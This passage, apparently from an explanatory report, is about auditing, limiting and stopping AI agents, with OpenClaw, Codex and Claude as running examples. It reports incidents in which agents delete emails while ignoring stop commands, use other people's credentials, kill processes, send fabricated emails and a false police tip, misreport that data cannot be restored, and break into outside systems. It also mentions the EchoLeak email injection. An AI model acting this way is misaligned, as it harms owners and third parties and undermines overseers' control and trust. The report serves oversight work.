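To test the idea, Shah and Kathrotia built a harness of this kind and ran 240 simulated tasks. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a dropped constraint, a reused approval or a hostile instruction with a falsely labeled source.

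| Records available | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | Harmless runs flagged, of 120 | Faults traced to the right step, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing of the stages of a run | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| New records, simple checks only | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| New records, all checks | 118 | 0 | 118 |

The simple checks, which compare identifiers and hashes without calling a model, missed cases where a summary had reworded a constraint so that it was no longer binding. Some of these cases could only be detected with a model. When the researchers removed the links that show which input led to which output, the number of faults they could trace fell from 118 to 58.

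The comparison favours the new records because the same researchers designed both the format and the faults, and each fault occurred at a point the records cover. Real failures will not always occur at such points. An agent that acts outside the harness leaves no record, a problem that Shah and Kathrotia leave open. Still, the tool-call log missed 100 of 120 faults, so any company that treats a list of tool calls as an audit log could miss many failures.

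Storage is a minor obstacle. The average record took up 524 bytes. If the workshop's agent produced 20 records in each of its 48 daily runs, the total would be about 0.5 megabytes a day, or 184 megabytes a year, excluding the emails and other content the records point to. Screenshots from an agent that works through a browser would take far more space, but they are hard to do without because nobody can retrieve an earlier view of a page that has changed.

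### How OpenClaw's background checks got a history

OpenClaw changed its record-keeping considerably in the second half of 2026. In July, its heartbeat created no task record, according to OpenClaw, but isolated scheduled jobs did. An overseer who opened the list of background tasks would have seen those jobs but not the heartbeat, although both could use the agent's tools.

The visible chat hid the heartbeat's prompts and any reply that only reported that all was well, so an owner could see them only in the underlying transcript. In July, OpenClaw's *Audit history* described a separate ledger that recorded which agent ran, when, and how the run ended. This ledger might have shown that the agent was active at 02:30, but not what it had read or written.

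The July design could have hidden an agent's report from the owner. An agent with nothing to report ended its reply with the marker HEARTBEAT_OK. The software dropped any reply that began or ended with this marker and had no more than 300 other characters. If the workshop's agent had written "Accepted Thursday for the timber and moved it in the calendar", followed by the marker, the owner would not have received the message, because the sentence has only about 60 characters. The agent was not supposed to combine an alert with the marker, but models don't always follow such instructions.

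By November these checks had become ordinary automation jobs with run histories, and the conversion keeps any history a check already had, according to OpenClaw. The bookkeeper can now start from a named job and look for the run at 02:30. An agent can also store a meaningful outcome in the history without sending a message, so a run that sends no message can still have a useful entry. According to OpenClaw, an interrupted run appears as a failure, and a run that someone stopped appears as an error with a note that it was stopped.

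Several gaps remain. The model still decides whether the work done in a check warrants a message. If an isolated run finishes while a command it started is still running, the history identifies the command, but the owner has to look up its result in a separate log. According to OpenClaw, some jobs created before it began recording owners have no recorded owner.

The history is also short. OpenClaw keeps finished runs for seven days and by default removes the sessions of isolated runs after 24 hours. If the workshop's check ran in isolation at 02:30 on Sunday, the bookkeeper could still find the run at 10:00 on Monday but might not be able to open its conversation. By the time the driver turned up on Thursday, only the outline of the run would remain, and if the supplier billed for the wasted journey two weeks later, that would be gone too. Administrators can set OpenClaw to keep sessions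 for longer, but they have to do so before the sessions are deleted.

### Scattered chats and empty runs

An employer who wants to review invoked agents may first have to find the records. One employee might use a chatbot through a private account on a phone, while another runs a programming agent that stores its sessions on a laptop. Records can be scattered this way without anyone hiding anything, and some are lost when an employee leaves or replaces a machine. A company can avoid much of this by providing one managed service and forbidding others, if employees comply.

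Ambient jobs are easier to list in one place, because a server has to hold the schedule. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* describes how administrators can see the scheduled routines and saved memory of Claude Tag, an agent that an organisation shares, in one place. Its actions, however, appear in the audit log of each connected tool, so a central list of jobs doesn't guarantee a central record of what they did. For example, a run that reads a message in one program and edits a file in another leaves traces in two logs.

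A schedule can reveal a missing record as well as a missed run, whereas a deleted chat leaves no visible gap.

The same schedule fills the log with runs in which the agent took no action. Checking every half hour produces up to 336 entries a week. If the agent acts on one check a day, seven of those entries, about 2%, contain an action. In OpenClaw's history, a run's execution status can be "ok", "error" or "skipped", so a run that sent four emails can have the same status as one that sent none. An invoked agent's log has fewer empty entries because each run starts when someone wants something done.

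Adding a field to each entry for the number of things the run changed outside the agent would largely solve this problem. The bookkeeper could then hide the 329 runs that changed nothing and read the seven that did. The scattered records of invoked agents are harder to repair afterwards, because a filter can't recover a session that nobody saved. Ambient agents have the advantage here, as long as their operators store the details of each action and not just a list of completed jobs.

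### What an investigator needs

After a serious incident, an investigator needs more than a list of the agent's actions to explain why it acted as it did. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose keeping logs of everything that went into and came out of the agent, documentation of the system and its changes, and details of the tools. The logs should cover each part of the software as well as the model. If a filter removed half of the supplier's email before the model read it, an investigator with only the model's transcript would reach the wrong explanation.

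Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the fault, and public notices described what could happen, but an outsider still could not determine why the defences had failed. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and the changes Microsoft made to its defences.

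A model's written reasoning can be valuable evidence because it may reveal a false assumption or an improper plan, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action. The workshop's agent might write "the owner prefers Thursdays" when it had no such information, so an investigator should compare the reasoning with what the agent had read.

Judging an agent's action also requires knowing the state of its tools at the time. For the 02:30 edit, the bookkeeper needs to know what the calendar contained then. If the owner did not add "workshop closed" to Thursday until Monday, the day was still free when the agent checked. An investigator who saw only the current calendar would blame the agent for ignoring an entry that did not yet exist.

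### The privacy cost of a complete log

A log that contains everything an agent read holds a second copy of the owner's private information. The workshop's agent goes through the whole inbox, which may include an employee's sick note, a customer's address and a supplier's bank details. The people who wrote those emails did not ask for an agent to read them or for a log to keep them. If the owner deletes the sick note from the inbox, the copy in the log remains.

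An ambient agent has to read each new message to find out whether it matters, so a full record of its work will usually contain more that is irrelevant to any given investigation. An invoked agent may read just as much if somebody asks it to tidy the inbox, but if the owner asks only about the timber, it can search for that supplier's messages and leave the rest alone.

OpenClaw's ledger avoids most of this by recording only the circumstances of an action. According to the August edition of OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the ledger never stores prompts, message texts, tool arguments or results. It keeps entries for up to 30 days, longer than the run history is kept. Three weeks after the edit, the bookkeeper might still learn that the agent used a calendar tool at 02:31 on Sunday and that the call succeeded, but would not learn which entry the agent changed. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the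 ledger covers the action but does not make it recoverable.

Even the circumstances can be sensitive, and OpenClaw does not record messages or the identity behind each run unless the owner asks it to. When it does record messages, it replaces names and addresses with codes that stay the same from one entry to the next. Anyone who can read the database also has the key needed to test a guess at a name, so the codes make identification harder but do not prevent it. The ledger can also lose entries when the system is overloaded or crashes, and OpenClaw warns that "absence of a row proves nothing".

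As a compromise, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping hashes and labels in the main record and the full texts in an encrypted store that few people can open. An auditor could do much of the work without reading any emails, and request the supplier's message only if there was a dispute. If someone has deleted that message, its hash can't restore the text and can only confirm whether a copy from elsewhere matches the original.

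Long memory makes the conflict worse. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the source of a stored memory for as long as the memory, so that an auditor can check where it came from. If the workshop's agent relies for five years on a note about a supplier, the email that the note came from must also stay for five years. An owner who wants to keep less data has to let the agent's memories expire as well.

### How long to keep the records

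Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a fixed initial period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They also recommend keeping logs longer where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it found a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. This protects confidential material, but after an incident only the customer's own records would be left.

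The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law may do so, because it requires organisations to collect and keep no more personal data than they need.

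Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, so they may not yet apply to a company in December 2026. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. A draft of the accompanying code of practice, which Ezell and colleagues quote, asked for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that kept few records could therefore meet this requirement with little detail.

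Whether a system counts as high-risk under the Act depends on its purpose, regardless of whether a person or a timer starts it. An agent that reschedules timber deliveries is almost certainly not high-risk. If the workshop's owner later lets the same inbox check sort job applications, it would probably become high-risk, because the Act lists software that filters applicants. Once the high-risk duties apply, the owner would need to keep at least six months of logs, but the inbox check's run history is now kept for seven days.

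## How an agent's task and permissions grow, and how they are ended

The workshop's owner set up the inbox check to handle deliveries, but it reads whatever arrives, and its instruction has no end date. It could end up sorting job applications without the owner ever deciding that it should. An invoked agent's task normally ends with its session, such as when the supplier has an answer on Monday and the owner closes the window. An ambient agent's task lasts until somebody ends it, and Anthropic describes always-on agents as running indefinitely.

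Scope creep can expand an agent's task (what it does) or its permissions (what it can reach). It happens when permissions pile up unnoticed, when a one-off request leaves a permanent process behind, when an agent edits the notes that guide it, or when software drops an early limit from a long conversation. If the owner adds invoices to the inbox check, the task grows by the owner's decision, so this isn't creep.

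### Permissions that pile up

Suppose the workshop's agent starts with access to email and the calendar. In March the owner gives it the job of comparing invoices with the accounts and connects the accounting program. In June the owner adds the job of ordering screws and connects a payment card. In August the owner cancels the screw job but leaves the card connected. If permissions belong to the agent as a whole, it can now spend money during its 02:30 inbox check, and an outsider's email could influence how it does so. Nobody decided to allow this combination, although each permission made sense when the owner granted it.

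There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Good results can lead to wider access, as they did for Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue tried OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks and came to trust it with small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then deliberately gave it her real inbox, but the test turned out to be a poor guide to what the agent would do there.

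Agents can also widen permissions themselves. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Opus 4.6 for programming and found that the model occasionally used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. Such settings remain in place after the request is finished unless someone tightens them.

OpenClaw prevents some of this growth by giving each job its own list of tools. According to OpenClaw, the program that converts old heartbeats into jobs also doesn't add models to the allowed list. If a heartbeat used a model that the agent's policy doesn't allow, the program drops that choice and reports it.

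### Requests that leave a process running

*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) describes how ordinary-looking requests left OpenClaw agents with work that had no end. A researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to write the time of its last check into a file, then monitor whether the file became out of date. Ash started two background scripts that looped endlessly, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources and that the processes would be hard to stop. But it left the scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

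The researcher also told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

The researcher was trying to cause loops, so these cases don't show how often loops occur in normal use. The wording of the requests also mattered. When the researcher asked Ash to check for changed files until nothing had changed, it stopped after about three minutes. The requests that led to endless processes had no stopping condition.

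These were invoked runs that created ambient work. An owner could find the job Flux had created in the list of scheduled jobs, but not Ash's scripts, which ran outside the scheduler.

### OpenAI's tests of a persistent mode

OpenAI has tested a mode in which Codex keeps working after it finishes a request. WIRED reported on 27 August 2026 that code for a "Persistent mode" had appeared in the command-line version of Codex. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*, which credits WIRED, says Codex would work in this mode until the user puts it to sleep. Gizmodo and *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* (2026) describe a "Proactivity" feature that would let Codex create follow-up tasks for itself.

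*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026) examines the model's instructions in Codex's public code. If the software runs the model again without a new request, the model should look for useful follow-up work. It checks active work every one to three minutes, which would amount to 480 to 1,440 checks a day, compared with 48 for the workshop's agent. It waits longer when progress is slow. Before each sleep, the model records its goal, the current state, what would count as finished, and when to check next.

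The instructions specify that "Persistence does not broaden that scope", and the model must ask before making outside changes that the user has not authorised. In the article's imagined example, a developer asks Codex to repair one unreliable software test. Codex repairs it, wakes itself several times to see whether the change passes the project's automatic checks, and reports success. It has also noticed two similar faults, but asks before changing them.

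In this example the task grows, because the developer never asked Codex to watch the checks, but the permissions stay the same. The extra work is probably welcome, but the model has to judge which follow-up work is useful. In ProAgentBench, which used more than 28,000 real events, the best model was right only 64.4% of the time about whether to offer help at a given moment, according to the article. If a user asks for continuous monitoring, the instructions forbid the model to end it early. This protects users from an agent that stops too soon, but then only a person can end the work.

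The article distinguishes agents by who decides when they wake and who decides what they do next. A person decides both for an ordinary scheduled job. In the "goal mode" that OpenAI already offers in Codex, the user's goal is both the first prompt and the test of whether the work is complete, while the agent sets its own pace. Persistent mode would leave both decisions to the model. The article treats this combination as new, but MJ Rathbun came close to it in February, when its operator told it to create and manage its own reminders.

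As of 3 September, OpenAI had not enabled the mode on its servers, no outside user had tried it, and OpenAI had no plans for an early launch. The instructions are therefore evidence of what OpenAI wants the model to do, but not of how well the model would follow them.

### Notes that change the job

An agent that can edit its own notes can change what it does on its next run. Suppose the workshop's agent writes in June that "this supplier may move deliveries by two days". In August, after accepting a slightly longer delay, it shortens the note to "accept this supplier's delivery changes". The owner's instruction hasn't changed since May, but the agent may now accept a delay of three weeks.

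During a run, an OpenClaw job can edit its own scratch notes but not those of other jobs, so this kind of growth stays within one job. But the notes can last a long time. When OpenClaw replaced the heartbeat, its conversion program copied supported text from the old checklist into the new job, so a sentence that an agent added in July could still influence the job in November. OpenClaw numbers the revisions of these notes, so an owner who writes down the number can later tell that the text has changed.

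*Agents of Chaos* gives mixed evidence about how agents use this freedom. Its agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. During their nine-day exchange, Ash and Flux moved from commenting on each other's messages to designing a coordination protocol, which they saved as a "skill", a set of instructions for later use. The researcher had asked them about coordination at the start but had not requested a protocol. The agents could also have written to-do lists to keep themselves working, but they rarely or never did so without explicit instructions and usually asked people what to do next. Scheduled jobs often failed to start during the study, which may explain some of this.

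An operator can prevent such drift by keeping the rules where the agent can read but not edit them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that keep audit logs and that several agents can share with different levels of access. In the workshop, the limit on delays could go in a protected file, while the agent's notes about each supplier stayed editable. The owner would then have to correct any outdated rule, because the agent couldn't.

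### How Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction

Yue asked OpenClaw to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The inbox was so large that the conversation exceeded the model's context window, so the software compressed the conversation. Yue said the compression had removed her original instruction.

The agent started deleting emails. A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, with a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She then ended all of the computer's processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys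 to her emails*. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

Gizmodo's article on persistent mode lists an agent "deleting a person's entire inbox overnight" among the problems of always-on assistants. If this refers to Yue's agent, it is misleading, because the run was invoked, and Yue was watching by early evening and objecting as it happened. The agent failed because the conversation grew long enough to trigger compression. Yue's test inbox could not have revealed the problem because it was too small to trigger compression.

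An ambient agent whose conversation grows for months can lose an instruction the same way, but jobs that start each run with a fresh context mostly avoid this. *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) explains that Codex offers both, with standalone automations that start afresh and "thread automations" that keep the full conversation. If the workshop's rule against long delays is part of a standalone job's saved instruction, the agent reads it 48 times a day. If the owner mentioned the rule only once, in a chat in May, the agent may lose it by the end of the summer.

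Better models can reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models retained instructions less reliably in long runs and that targeted training reduced this problem.

A limit enforced outside the conversation is more reliable. If Yue's agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, forgetting the instruction would have done little harm. By default, Codex has no network access, and on a user's own computer the operating system restricts which files it can change, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. These restrictions stay in place even if a summary of the conversation omits them. They do not help when a limit was never set, as with the gap in the instructions behind the false police tip discussed later.

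### Overreach after a clear request

An agent can also exceed its task within minutes of a clear request. Anthropic reported several cases in the system card (safety report) it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

- A user asked for a code change to be submitted on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it.
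- The model needed to search a company knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the computer and used it to question a bot in a public channel, from the user's account.
- The model thought a process it had started was broken. It shut down every process the user was running on that system.

Anthropic also tested the model on tasks that could not be completed as assigned. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, the model sometimes wrote one using invented information and sent it. It took such unapproved steps more often than earlier models when it used graphical interfaces, even when its instructions discouraged them. In programming work, better instructions helped, and Anthropic changed Claude Code accordingly.

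The test results overstate how often the model would do this in everyday use, because Anthropic designed the tasks to be impossible. Anthropic also found Opus 4.6 less likely than its predecessors to take directly destructive actions. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that ran on this model rarely started work unprompted. Opus 4.6 seems to have gone too far in trying to finish the tasks it had, rather than in looking for new ones.

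In the GitHub and Slack cases, the model lacked something it needed and found a substitute. Narrow permissions are therefore not enough if the agent can reach other people's credentials. These cases arose during work that staff had requested, so an agent acting on a human request can still choose methods the person would reject.

A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, behaved better. In tests where it continued from a supplied beginning of its own work, it acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model. In Anthropic's monitoring, it circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. If the workshop's agent produced five outputs in each of its 48 daily runs, that would mean up to about nine such cases a year. The true number could be much lower, and an agent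 managing a delivery calendar has fewer reasons to circumvent restrictions than one working on a software company's network.

### Stopping a run leaves its trigger in place

Yue's messages failed to stop her agent because they were only more text for the model to read. Ending the processes stopped it without relying on the model. But if a timer had started that run, it would have started the agent again after a restart, because OpenClaw keeps its scheduled jobs in a database.

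| What the owner does | What this ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Types "stop" in the chat | The run, if the model complies | The run, if it does not |
| Stops the run | The current work | The next run, when the trigger fires |
| Disables or removes the job | Future runs of that job | Other jobs and background scripts |
| Shuts down the agent's software | Runs inside that software | Scheduled jobs, after a restart |
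| Withdraws access to the mailbox | Reading and sending email | Work with other tools |

Suppose the workshop's agent is sending wrong replies at 02:30. If the owner only stops the run, the agent starts again at 03:00. If incoming emails trigger the agent, the next one might start it within seconds. The safest first step is often to withdraw the agent's access at the email provider, which the owner may be able to do by phone. However, some services still accept a credential for a short time after it is withdrawn, and every other job that uses the mailbox will fail. The owner can then disable the job and check for timers or scripts that the agent created. At this stage, disabling the job is better than removing it because the bookkeeper can still read its settings.

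An owner in a hurry could think OpenClaw's older switch for heartbeats stops all automations. It now affects only the default check and the jobs that replaced heartbeats, so the invoice job would continue. The follow-up to a background command can run even with the scheduler off.

Stopping the run is enough to end most invoked agents because no trigger remains to restart them. The exceptions are runs that leave something behind, such as Ash's scripts.

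### Limits that end a task without anyone remembering to

An ambient job that continues until someone ends it will keep running if its owner forgets about it. The owner can avoid this by deciding in advance when the job should end. *From Reactive to Proactive* recommends that the prompt for a recurring job explain what to do each time and when to stop or ask for input. The workshop's owner might write "handle delivery changes until the showroom order is complete". This takes almost no effort, but it relies on the model to recognise when the task is finished, and some tasks, such as watching an inbox, have no natural end.

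An expiring permission ends on a fixed date whether or not the model detects that the work is done. If the payment card's access lapsed after 30 days, the cancelled screw job could leave it connected for at most 30 days. The average would be about 15 days if cancellations were spread evenly over the period, or 45 days with a 90-day limit. The shorter limit requires more renewal decisions, about 97 a year for an agent with eight permissions, compared with about 32 at 90 days. That many requests could cause approval fatigue.

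Expiry can also interrupt work that is still needed. If access to the calendar lapses on a Saturday, the agent can answer the supplier on Sunday but can't record the new date. It might look for another way to get access, as Opus 4.6 did when it was not logged in to GitHub. When a permission has expired, the agent should therefore stop the job and tell the owner, and it should not have access to other credentials.

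Giving each job its own permissions limits what any one run can do. Suppose the workshop has five jobs that share eight permissions. That makes 40 combinations of job and permission, although the work may need only 12. Separate permissions would remove the other 28, including the inbox check's access to the card. But the owner would have to set up and maintain five lists, and a job couldn't handle an unexpected situation that required a tool from another job's list.

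Spending limits stop runaway costs, but they can miss a cheap process that never ends. Ash and Flux averaged about 6,700 tokens a day, which few budgets would block. A one-day time limit would have ended their exchange eight days earlier. Limits per run can also allow high total use. With a cap of 50,000 tokens per run, 48 runs a day could use 2.4 million, so an ambient job also needs a daily or monthly cap. Persistent mode would make such a cap more important, because the model chooses how often to check. Any hard limit can stop an agent between two related actions, such as answering the supplier and changing the calendar.

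Periodic renewal applies to the whole job. Every three months, for example, the owner reviews what the job has done and decides whether it should continue. If the owner doesn't answer, the job ends. Five jobs would require 20 decisions a year, far fewer than renewing each permission monthly. The owner can also judge a complete task more easily than a single technical permission. However, a useful job stops if the owner is on holiday when the request arrives. A reminder two weeks earlier would make this less likely.

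### Comparing permissions granted, used and needed

An overseer can measure creep by comparing the permissions the agent has, those it has used recently, and those its current jobs need. For the workshop in September, the three lists might look like this.

| Permission | Granted | Used in the last 90 days | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
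| Edit the calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the accounts | Yes | No | Yes, for a report in January |
| Read staff files | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay by card | Yes | No | No |
| Delete email | Yes | No | No |
| Change the website | Yes | No | No |
| Read the stock list | No | No | Yes |

The agent has eight permissions but needs only four for its jobs, so 50% are excess. If it had three permissions in May and needed all three, the excess has risen from zero to 50% in four months.

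Removing every unused permission would be a mistake here because it would remove access to the accounts, which the agent needs in January, and leave access to the staff files, which it reads without needing to. The staff files deserve attention first because the agent is already going beyond its task by reading them. The missing access to the stock list also matters, since an agent without a permission it needs may guess or find a workaround.

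The first column comes from the agent's settings and the second from its logs, if they go back far enough. OpenClaw's ledger keeps entries for at most 30 days, so the owner would have to save a copy each month to cover 90 days. A person has to fill in the last column by reading each job's instruction and deciding what it requires, because the logs may include permissions the agent used but didn't need. If they are unsure, they can withdraw a permission for a week and see what fails, preferably when a failure would do little damage.

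This comparison is easier for an ambient agent with stable jobs. The inbox check runs up to 1,440 times in 30 days under the same instruction, so a permission it never uses in that time is probably unnecessary. An invoked agent may get a different request every day, so the permissions it used last month are less useful for predicting what it will need tomorrow.

Counting permissions does not detect every kind of growth. The workshop's agent needs the same permission to accept a three-week delay as a two-day delay. To notice that the agent had begun accepting longer delays, the owner would have to track its decisions, for example by recording the longest delay it accepted each month.

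## How unintended behaviour is noticed, and how long it takes

At 02:31 on a Sunday, the workshop's agent accepted a delivery for Thursday. Nobody noticed the mistake until the driver arrived to find the workshop closed, though a phone call on Monday would have prevented the trip. If the driver arrived at 09:00, the mistake went unnoticed for about four days and six hours.

The delay in noticing unintended behaviour has three parts. The first lasts until a record of the action exists, the second until a person or a monitoring program reads the record, and the third until a responsible person understands what it means.

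detection delay = wait for a record + wait for a reader + wait for understanding

In the workshop, the email program stored the reply within seconds, so the first wait was negligible. Almost all of the four-day delay came from nobody opening the sent mail. If the owner had read the reply on Sunday but forgotten about the closure on Thursday, the third wait would have caused the same delay.

The remedy depends on what delays the owner in noticing the behaviour. A better log won't help if the owner never opens it, and daily reviews do little when the owner can't tell a bad reply from a good one.

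### Who noticed, and after how long

The best-known case with a user present happened in July 2025, when an agent from Replit, a programming tools company, deleted a live database. The investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application. He discovered the loss and questioned the agent, which confirmed the deletion but wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

The table compares this case with six others. Earlier sections covered Summer Yue's inbox and MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. The delay is the time from the action, or the first in a series of actions, until someone responsible knew about it.

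| Incident | Trigger | Attended? | Who noticed | Evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a database, July 2025 | User's request | Yes | The user | Missing data, the agent's answers | Probably hours at most |
| OpenClaw deletes Summer Yue's emails, February 2026 | User's request | Yes, at least by early evening | The user | The agent's messages | Probably minutes |
| MJ Rathbun attacks Scott Shambaugh, February 2026 | Probably a timer | No | The target | A link the agent posted | Short for the target, unknown for the operator |
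| Claude sends police a false tip, July 2026 | A company test | No | Anthropic | An internal review | 72 days |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | A company test | No | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Security alerts, stolen credentials | Up to 2½ days for Hugging Face, 9 days for OpenAI |
| Claude enters an outside company's systems, April 2026 | A company test | No | Anthropic | A search of 141,006 test runs | About 3 to 4 months |
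| Claude enters outside systems, January 2026 | A company test | No | Anthropic | Transcripts that the first search had missed | About 6 to 8 months |

The two users who were present noticed the unintended behaviour within minutes or hours, while the companies that left agents to work alone took between nine days and several months. This is evidence about the effect of having someone present more than about the effect of how an agent is started. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI started the tests on purpose, so these were invoked runs, but nobody watched them.

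Seven incidents are too few to establish a typical delay for either kind of run. The table also omits incidents that nobody has noticed yet, whose delays are still growing, and many mistakes that users caught at once, because a user who stops an agent in time has little reason to report it to the press.

### Records that nobody read

Claude's false tip came from an automated test. Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. At 11:27 pm on 18 July, the model filled in the site's tip form. It left the name and contact fields empty and wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description, according to Bot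 Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

There were two records from that night, one in Anthropic's test data and one among the site's tips. The site recorded the tip as spam, and it never reached the police centre that vets such information. This kept investigators from following a false lead, but it also made it unlikely that anyone there would ask where the tip came from.

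Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's report gives the date of the alert as 8 October. The police learned of the tip at least 81 days after it arrived, and only then looked it up in their records. They called the delay unacceptable.

Someone who read the transcript promptly might still not have flagged the run. Anthropic had forbidden the model to open accounts or log in to them, buy things, enter personal data or send anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as Bot Mutiny quotes from the company's report. A program that checked the transcript against these rules would probably have found no violation, unless it counted a false police tip as destructive. The reader needed to recognise that the form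 was sensitive. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting "a sensitive form on a real website" as a separate category.

The April and January intrusions had also left records that nobody read in time. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Within a day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

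That search covered 141,006 runs, but it missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts showed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

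In one of the three incidents from the first search, Claude published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had downloaded and run it. The removal limited the damage, but Anthropic learned of the package only much later, through its own review.

### Warnings that people misjudged

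People at OpenAI saw warning signs well before the break-in, and some of those signs came from agents in training. The agents involved in the break-in were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware of the board's significance in early July |
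| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found an unauthorised user account on it | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned that Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
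| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face and realised that its agents were probably responsible |

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, 46 days after the first sign in the table and 14 days after the June alert. By 27 June the security tool had raised an alert and people had investigated it, so only the third wait remained for that activity. To the staff on call, the activity apparently looked like a test behaving oddly, and in July it looked like a compromised service that needed repair. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

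Even the final step depended partly on luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because an intruder had used them. If OpenAI's responders had not found the credentials, the two companies might have kept investigating the same incident separately.

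Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner, although it knew nothing about the test. The agents first obtained data from its production systems early on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut their network access. A language model that sorts security signals helped reveal the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

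Hugging Face could have detected the attack even sooner. Several of its tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or gave them a high enough priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

To understand the attack, Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the days it says such work usually takes. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an openly available model on its own computers. An overseer who plans to use AI to read an agent's records should therefore check in advance that the model will accept material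 from an attack.

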